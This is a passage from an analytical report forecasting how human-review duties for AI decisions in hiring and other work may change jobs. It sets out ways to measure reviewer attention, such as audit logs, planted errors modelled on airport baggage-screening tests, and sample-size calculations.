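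The pressure is more likely to come from managers who want a single number to show that their reviewers are paying attention. An override rate of zero looks bad, as Cigna's batches of signatures did, and managers may respond by setting a minimum rate, which could make decisions much less accurate. Suppose an AI tool gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a careful reviewer corrects three of the five mistakes. The override rate is 3%, and 98 decisions end up right. If the company requires a rate of 10%, the reviewer has to reverse seven more decisions without being able to tell which two are still wrong. Nearly all seven will have been correct, so only about 91 decisions will end up right.

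The forecast is no higher than 50% because a company might notice that its results were getting worse and drop the target, or might never publish it.

### Longer records and AI checkers

In Epic's data, clinical notes were already getting longer while taking less time to write, though the fall in time may have been due to chance. AI drafting makes it easier to write longer documents in less time in other jobs too, as it does for the Denver recruiters. The main reason to doubt the forecast of longer forms is that employers are not paid by the item. The forms may stay short if employers' lawyers decide that every extra sentence is a risk.

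Companies will probably hand much of the checking to AI because they have few other ways to handle the volume of output. Some of Anthropic's employees already have one agent review another's work. Other companies have less to check, but many will also want to save on wages.

Colorado has banned AI help in the reviews that rejected candidates request. Crenshaw had asked the state to drop the ban because AI-assisted review is standard practice in insurance and finance. Companies can still use AI to check the original decision. Software will probably check every decision beforehand, while people handle the complaints. The human reviewers would then see the angriest applicants and the strangest errors, but few ordinary decisions to compare them with.

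Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop on AI and jobs, suggest dividing the work more carefully, giving AI more to do when a qualified person can easily inspect the output, someone can correct an error before it causes serious harm, and little depends on the result. Checking a job advertisement for typos meets all three conditions, but checking a rejection may not meet the second, because by the time anyone finds the mistake the job has gone to someone else. Companies that choose by cost alone will probably automate both checks.

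### More checking, fewer beginners

Many people already supervise AI even though their job description doesn't mention it. Staney cites a JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers, in which 59% of those who used several AI systems said that delegating to them and managing them had become a meaningful part of the job. Only 24% said this work appeared in their job description or performance goals.

Oversight rules give employers a reason to close that gap, because a written job description is an easy way to show that a reviewer had the authority and expertise to decide. Large insurers and lenders will probably also create full-time reviewing jobs. Seyfarth described the August draft as making human review "a staffed, documented process", and a company with thousands of rejections a month may find it easier to train ten specialists than to interrupt hundreds of managers. Elsewhere, most checking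 will probably become an extra duty for existing employees, and adding it to their job descriptions will not give them more time for it.

The forecast for young workers depends mainly on AI's ability to do junior work, and oversight duties are likely to explain only a small part of any fall in their hiring. The shrinking share of junior staff among Anthropic's hires and tentative signs of slower hiring among Americans aged 22 to 25 support the forecast. Evidence from Singapore weighs against it. Wu and colleagues report that firms there more often said AI had led them to redesign roles (18.9%) than to cut staff (6.2%). Entry-level openings for professionals, managers, executives and technicians rose slightly, from 32,500 in December 2025 to 32,800 in March 2026. Three months is too short to show a trend, though, and only 28.5% of firms had adopted AI.

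Wu and colleagues worry more about what the remaining juniors will do. The tasks easiest to hand to AI are frequent, procedural and simple to check, and juniors have traditionally learned from them. A trainee who has read a thousand ordinary applications is better able to notice an odd ranking. The white paper gives no measurements of this loss. It proposes that employers set aside enough real review work, including cases where the AI fails, to keep people's skills up. In its example of a survey run partly by AI, researchers would do the first round of coding the answers themselves, so that the AI's version could not influence them and junior staff would get practice.

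### Lasting habits and lost skill

Doctors' notes kept getting longer even after the 2021 billing reform, so it is reasonable to expect AI oversight records to outlast the rules behind them. A form that software fills in is even easier to keep than a template that a doctor has to read. But hiring software is easier to change than the habits of thousands of doctors. A supplier can remove the form for every customer on the same day, much as Geisinger shortened its emergency notes by rewriting the templates centrally.

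Colorado provides an early, imperfect test of the forecast. Before the legislature repealed the 2024 act, some companies presumably started building the risk-management programmes it would have required. If those programmes are still running in 2028 with no customer or other law requiring them, that will suggest that preparation alone can create a lasting routine. If companies have scrapped them, that will weaken the forecast only slightly, because no company had spent a year complying with the act.

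The forecast about lost skill is the least reliable. There is perhaps a 50% chance that researchers will publish a suitable trial by the end of 2029. If they do, there is about a 20% chance that it will show the duty caused a loss of skill, which gives the overall 10% in the table. A gain seems somewhat more likely, at about 30%, and no clear difference is the most likely result.

These odds reflect how little the experiments show. Giving reasons made students worse at judging jam, but being responsible for accuracy made other students check an automated flight aid more carefully. Neither experiment tested experienced workers after months of overseeing AI. The Polish doctors and the programmers who used an AI assistant are better evidence for a loss of skill, but their problem was less practice, and a duty to check could restore some of it. One well-run trial should change these odds a great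 deal.

Wu and colleagues point out that audit trails and sign-off rules assume that reviewers remain able to use them. If AI takes over the practice that reviewers need, a company may follow the same oversight procedure in 2030 as in 2026 and get much less from it. This problem is related to, but separate from, oversight duties weakening the people who perform them.

### Will the duties matter at all?

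A sceptic could reasonably predict that most of these laws will have almost no effect on daily work. New York City barely enforced its hiring-audit law, and Colorado's enforcement is on hold. After the hold ends, and throughout the period these forecasts cover, a company that has ignored the law will usually have 60 days to fix the problem before the state can sue. A busy recruiter might sensibly do nothing until the state sends a letter. Staney also notes that job openings rose to 7.7 million in October 2026 while hires slipped, and expects lean recruiting teams to have less time for each list of candidates.

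This argument counts strongly against predictions that recruiters will spend hundreds of extra hours on paperwork, but less against the prediction that standard forms will spread. Companies often buy cheap protection against a risk they consider small, and law firms and software suppliers stand to gain from reminding them of it.

The duties could also improve decisions, as some checks and reminders have in medicine. Surgical complications fell in the Norwegian checklist trial, and doctors with computer reminders did more of the tests their own rules called for. In Denver, reading all 100 applications properly would probably uncover some good candidates whom the tool ranked low. But the Norwegian hospitals introduced their checklist carefully and the doctors got their reminders while they could still act, whereas a form that a recruiter confirms after choosing has neither advantage.

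Crenshaw argued almost the reverse in October, that the presumption would remove the incentive to conduct human review because a careful reviewer who agreed with the tool would trigger the presumption anyway. That goes too far, since only a careful reviewer has the evidence to rebut the presumption. But the incentive does disappear if software can produce equally convincing evidence for careful and careless reviewers.

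For the typical American workplace under such a duty at the end of 2029, the author estimates a 40% chance of noticeably more documentation with little change in the quality of decisions, a 30% chance of a negligible effect, a 20% chance of clearly better decisions, and a 10% chance of worse decisions, for example because of override targets or rigid cut-offs. The first enforcement cases could shift these odds. Better decisions become more likely if Colorado's attorney general asks employers how long their reviewers spent and then questions a few of those reviewers about real candidates. If the office asks only for completed forms, employers can supply them without reviewing candidates more carefully.

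## Could the changes be detected early?

Some signs should appear early, because people can change how they click and write within weeks of a new rule, while a loss of skill may take years to show. A randomised trial of an oversight duty may not appear before 2030, and an employer that waits for a lawsuit or a serious mistake will learn late that its reviewers have changed how they work. The table lists eight possible measures, roughly in the order they are likely to change. The times are the author's estimates.

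| Measure | When it might move | Does the employer already have the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the software and pages opened | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Repeated text in review notes | Weeks | Yes |
| Spread of review times | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Override rate | Months | Yes |
| Records clustered just above a required minimum | Months | Yes, if there is a minimum |
| Match between the record and an observed review | Months | No |
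| Share of seeded errors that reviewers catch | Months | No |
| Results on tests without AI | Months to years | No |

### From security log to measure of work

Researchers have used the logs of electronic health records for years to measure what doctors do. The logs started as a security tool. From 2005, a federal rule required American health care organisations to record activity in systems that held patients' information, which let them check who had opened a record. *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020) reports that virtually all American systems now log at least who opened a record, which patient it belonged to, when they opened it and what they did there.

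Researchers have to make several decisions to turn these entries into minutes of work. Suppose a doctor opens a note at 1:05 and does nothing else in the software until 1:09. The doctor may have been reading for four minutes or may have left the room, so researchers have to choose how long a gap can last before it counts as a break. They also have to match actions to tasks, since a doctor looking at test results could be preparing for a visit or answering a patient's message. In their study of the 2021 billing reform, Maisel and colleagues counted the time from the first keystroke in a note until the doctor saved it, with a cut-off after 60 seconds of inactivity, and divided the week's total by the number of visits.

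Sinsky, Rule and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics for assessing physician activity using electronic health record log data*, proposed seven standard measures so that studies could be compared. Five measure time: total time in the record, work outside working hours, and time on documentation, prescriptions and the inbox. The sixth measures teamwork on orders, and the seventh, which they called aspirational, measures how much undivided attention the doctor gives a patient during a visit. Managers were already interested in such figures. In a 2018 survey of American hospitals, 53% reported using data from their record systems to track clinicians' documentation time, according to *Measuring time clinicians spend using EHRs in the inpatient setting* (2021).

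Researchers have continued to use different definitions. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies published between July 2019 and December 2021. Epic's method treats a gap of more than five seconds between clicks or keystrokes as inactivity, while Cerner's allows up to 45 seconds between actions. The studies that used fixed clock times to define work outside normal hours used seven different sets of times. Only eight of the 102 studies reported checking their measures against another source.

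In the studies that Rule, Chiang and Hribar reviewed, log-based estimates of time spent in the record per visit ranged from 33% below the directly observed time to 43% above it. Logs are more accurate about when something happened than about how long it took. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022) observed 101 primary care visits and found that log times differed from observed times by about a minute or less on average.

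Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, checked clinicians' computer logs against screen recordings in a children's intensive care unit. The median time between logging in and logging out was 61 minutes a day in the logs and 63 in the recordings. But when the researchers estimated active time from the logs, counting at most one minute for each gap between actions, the median was 10 minutes, compared with 47 in the recordings. Much of this difference comes from how active time was defined. In the recordings, clinicians counted as inactive only during an idle period that ended with the software locking the screen, so several minutes of quiet reading still counted as active. The two estimates of active time were fairly well correlated (0.72), so the logs could often be used to distinguish busy days from quiet ones, even though the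 number of minutes was wrong.

A supplier's figure for "active minutes" is a poor measure of AI oversight, because reviewers mostly read. A recruiter who studies a CV for four minutes without scrolling may look idle, and so may one who is on the phone to a candidate's former employer. An employer would do better to record when each review starts and ends, and which documents the reviewer opens. It should also keep the raw logs, because suppliers sometimes change their definitions without notice, which could look like a change in how people work.

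### Notes, times and overrides

The amount of repeated text will probably change next. A phrase repeated in one patient's notes may be correct, because the patient still has the same illness, but using the same two sentences about 40 different job applicants is harder to justify. An employer could measure how much of each justification also appears in the same recruiter's previous five. If the share rises from 30% to 70% in the first three months of a new duty, the recruiter has probably started using a formula.

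AI drafting makes this measure less useful, because software can word the same empty reason in 40 different ways. It would then be better to count the notes that contain a relevant fact the AI did not supply, such as something the candidate said in an interview. Somebody has to read a sample of notes, but 50 would take only an hour or two.

**The spread of review times** can change while the average stays the same. Suppose a careful reviewer spends one minute on each of 50 easy cases and five minutes on each of 50 hard ones, while another spends three minutes on every case. Both take 300 minutes, but the second gives hard cases no extra time and may be working to a quota. The spread can also narrow because a month's cases were unusually similar, so the employer should check whether reviewers still spend longer on the cases experts consider difficult.

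**Override rates** are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a falling rate can mean either that the tool has improved or that reviewers have become worse at catching its mistakes. If an AI tool makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions and reviewers catch 80% of them, they will correctly override it eight times. If that number later falls to four, the tool may be making only five mistakes, with reviewers still catching 80% of them. Or it may still be making 10, with reviewers now catching only 40%.

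**Clustering** appears when a rule sets a minimum. A company that requires at least three minutes per review can compare how many reviews last 2.5 to 3 minutes with how many last 3 to 3.5 minutes. Before the rule, the two counts should be similar. If they were 90 and 85 before the rule and are 10 and 240 afterwards, people are aiming for the minimum. Some may be using the extra time to read, while others just wait for it to pass. The same check works for a minimum word count in notes. Colorado's rules set no such minimum, so clustering there would mostly reflect companies' own policies.

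All these measures come from the record, so they miss whatever it omits or misstates. An employer can find out more by comparing a sample of records with what actually happened, as researchers did in two American emergency departments. Using screen recordings would cost less than sending an observer. If a form states that the recruiter considered the candidate's work history, a recording can show whether the recruiter opened the page showing it, but not whether they thought about it. With 100 sampled reviews, an estimate that half the statements are accurate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

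### How airports test baggage screeners

Employers can come closer to measuring whether a review works by seeding errors, which means placing known mistakes among the cases people are reviewing and counting how often they catch them. Airports have used the same idea for more than 20 years.

Real bombs in cabin baggage are extremely rare, so screeners get little feedback, and people are more likely to miss something they rarely see. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the solution that many airports have adopted. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the image again with the fictional threat removed.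 At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

The best evidence that these scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from one European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners between 2015 and 2019. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners caught 79% of those items, and those who did better on the fictional threats also tended to do better on the real ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an earlier, smaller study of another group found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in a second.

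The airport's scores also became less informative over time. In the first six months, it took 93 images per screener to distinguish better screeners from worse ones with a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for such tests. By the last six months, it took 189. The average catch rate had risen to around 90%, so screeners' scores differed less. Screeners may have become better at the job, but they may also have learned to recognise the images, because the airport was replacing as few as 10% of the images a year.

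Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) ran into a similar problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. They correlated screeners' scores on odd days with their scores on even days. The correlation was only 0.33 for cabin baggage, where the inserted threats were easy to spot, even with seven months of data, but it reached 0.70 after one month for hold baggage, where the test images were harder. To be useful, a seeded error therefore has to be hard enough that a competent reviewer will sometimes miss it.

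The inserted images also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and about a third looked artificial or implausible. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. In a later experiment with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that threats were easier to spot when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. They estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, a small difference.

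A high catch rate is not always a sign of good judgment, because someone who flags almost everything will catch nearly every seeded error and waste a lot of other people's time. An employer has to count false alarms as well. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin baggage data, some screeners almost never raised an alarm when there was no inserted threat, while one did so 19% of the time.

### Planting a mistake in AI output

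A company that uses AI to summarise and rank applications for driving jobs could add a fictional applicant whose file contains a current driving licence, with an AI summary that wrongly lists the licence as expired. Only a recruiter who reads the file can notice the error, and one who does has a good chance of noticing it. After the recruiter decides, the software would reveal the test and remove the applicant.

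Inventing the whole applicant is safer than altering a real person's summary, because no real applicant loses a job if a reviewer misses the error. It also lets the company check in advance how difficult and realistic each case is. Airports can similarly test hold baggage screeners with prepared images of complete bags. Cabin baggage screeners, however, can see the passengers and their luggage, so the software has to insert images of threats into scans of real bags.

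Doctors, like cabin screeners, could recognise a wholly invented case, since a doctor who has just seen 20 patients will know that a note about a twenty-first is a test. A hospital could instead put an invented finding into an AI draft about a real patient, but it would need a very dependable way of removing the finding before anybody used the note. It would be safer to have doctors check old, anonymised drafts against the transcripts in a separate session, though they would probably read more carefully then than at the end of a clinic.

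Seeded errors are hardest to write when spotting them takes tacit judgment. Whoever plants a mistake has to know that it is one, so the tests will contain many wrong dates and missing licences, but few candidates who meet every requirement and would still be a poor choice for reasons an experienced recruiter can only partly explain. Companies could reduce this bias by collecting real AI errors that people discovered weeks later and placing them in new cases.

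### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose reviewers now catch 80% of seeded errors and the employer wants to know if this falls to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of detecting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, the number of seeded errors it needs in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

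The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The square of their sum is 7.84. With catch rates of 0.8 and 0.7, the employer therefore needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290, seeded errors in each period. If 20 reviewers each see five seeded errors a week, that takes three weeks before the change and three weeks after it.

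| Fall in the catch rate | Seeded errors needed in each period | Weeks for 20 reviewers at five a week each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | About 80 | 1 |
| 80% to 70% | About 290 | 3 |
| 80% to 75% | About 1,090 | 11 |

A team can therefore detect a large fall within weeks, but would need about five months to collect the two samples needed to detect a five-point fall with much confidence. For a single reviewer who sees five seeded errors a week, detecting even the fall from 80% to 70% would take more than a year of data from each period, so seeded errors are a poor basis for disciplining individuals.

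The calculation assumes that every reviewer is equally likely to catch an error. If some are much better than others, 15 results from one person give less information about the group than 15 results from different people. Buser and colleagues' figures imply fairly small differences between airport screeners. If recruiters differed by about as much, comparing two groups of 20 would take roughly 350 to 440 seeded errors in each group. Testing the same 20 people twice removes most of this problem, though the result is still less certain if they change by different amounts.

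Frequent checking also produces false alarms. An employer that ran 12 independent comparisons a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have about a 46% chance of seeing at least one statistically significant result even if nothing had changed. It should test again after a first bad result and investigate if the second is bad too.

### Testing people without the AI

Reviewers can catch seeded errors with help from a second AI tool. If they all start doing this, their catch rate may rise while their own skill declines, and only a test without AI can detect that decline.

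An employer could test staff every six months, using past cases on which several experts agreed. It would need at least two sets of cases, with half the staff taking set A first and the other half taking set B first. Otherwise, an easier second set would look like an improvement in skill. The tests should include some cases in which the experts found their reasons hard to put into words, since those are closest to tacit judgment.

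The results of these tests will probably be the last thing to change. An experienced recruiter may rely on old knowledge for years, so it makes sense to report beginners' results separately. If people hired in 2027 are worse after two years than people hired in 2024 were at the same stage, the tests may show it long before the experienced staff get any worse. But the employer can make this comparison only if it has already tested the 2024 group.

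### Collecting a baseline before the rules start

Some baselines can be reconstructed later, but others have to be measured at the time. A company can calculate last year's review times from old logs if it has kept them, but the children's hospital that Sinha and colleagues studied kept its screen recordings for only 14 days. To measure how many seeded errors a team catches in 2026, someone has to plant them before the year ends.

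Colorado's duties begin in less than four weeks, on 1 January 2027, so most employers there will have to rely on logs they already have. The EU has postponed its requirements until December 2027 for hiring and credit and August 2028 for medical devices, so European employers could run two or three rounds of seeded errors and a set of tests without AI before they have to comply.

They should also write down how the work was organised. Wu and colleagues recommend a "workflow record" that sets out what the AI may do, where people review or override it, what happens when it fails, and how much effort goes into checking and repair. Researchers will need this to interpret the numbers. If a company switches to a better AI model in the same month as a new duty begins, a record of the date may prevent researchers from attributing the model's effects to the duty.

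A comparison group helps with the same problem. Suppose an international company has one hiring team in the EU and another outside it that hires for local jobs. Both use the same AI tool, and only the first comes under the EU's rules. The results might look like this:

| Share of seeded errors caught | June to November 2027 | December 2027 to May 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the EU | 80% | 71% | 9 points lower |
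| Team outside the EU | 80% | 77% | 3 points lower |
| Difference between the changes | | | 6 points |

Both teams got worse, perhaps because a new version of the tool made people trust it more. The extra six points are the estimated effect of the duty if the two teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly test that assumption by checking whether the teams changed by similar amounts during the baseline period.

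This design needs more data because it uses four measurements instead of two. To detect a difference of 10 points between the changes, each team would need about 540 seeded errors in each period, which would take 20 reviewers about five and a half weeks. A new manager in either team could produce the same result at a single company, so results from a dozen companies would be much more convincing.

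A national employer could make a similar comparison between its recruiters in Colorado and those in a US state with no such law. If the court's hold on enforcement ends in the middle of 2027, researchers will have a second date to study and can see whether people react to the duty itself or to the chance of a penalty. The comparison between states will fail if the employer introduces Colorado's forms everywhere, which is often simpler than running two systems. Companies may also start complying before the deadline, so a baseline from the last month before it could already include part of the effect.

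Employers in the EU have a better option while compliance is still voluntary. A company with 12 hiring teams could introduce its new review procedure to three teams each quarter, in random order, and finish before December 2027. Norwegian hospitals introduced the surgical checklist in a similar way. All 12 teams would get any new version of the AI at the same time, so differences between teams would mainly reflect the procedure. This would be close to the missing experiment on oversight duties, and the company would have to introduce the procedure anyway.

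### What could go wrong with the measurements

Even a good study could find no change in the first year and miss a loss of tacit skill, because reviewers may keep catching planted mistakes long after they have stopped developing the judgment to catch unfamiliar ones. An early result that shows no decline is therefore better evidence of how well reviewers check now than of how well they will check in 2030.

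The AI will also change during the study. Its mistakes will probably become rarer and harder to see, and seeded errors modelled on last year's mistakes will become too easy, as the airport's images may have. The employer has to keep adding new errors while repeating some old ones, so that it can tell whether a lower catch rate means worse reviewers or harder tests.

Measures also lose value when people's jobs depend on them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fictional threats, which gives screeners a reason to look for signs that an image is artificial. Reviewers who know that managers count repeated phrases will vary their wording. Employers can fairly tell staff that seeded errors exist, as the European airport did, but should not reveal which cases contain them. They should also report results for teams instead of ranking individuals, and change some measures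 from time to time.

Catching mistakes is also only part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which depends partly on what reviewers can do once they find an error. A team that catches 90% of errors will protect few applicants if managers routinely ignore its objections.

Finally, monitoring reviewers creates more work and more records. If 20 people each review five seeded errors a week, and each review takes three minutes, the 100 reviews take five hours. If each of the 100 errors also takes five minutes to prepare, the weekly total is a little over 13 hours, or nearly 700 hours a year. Running the tests for three weeks twice a year would cut this to about 80 hours and still detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught. Some employers could free up those hours by dropping a form that nobody reads.
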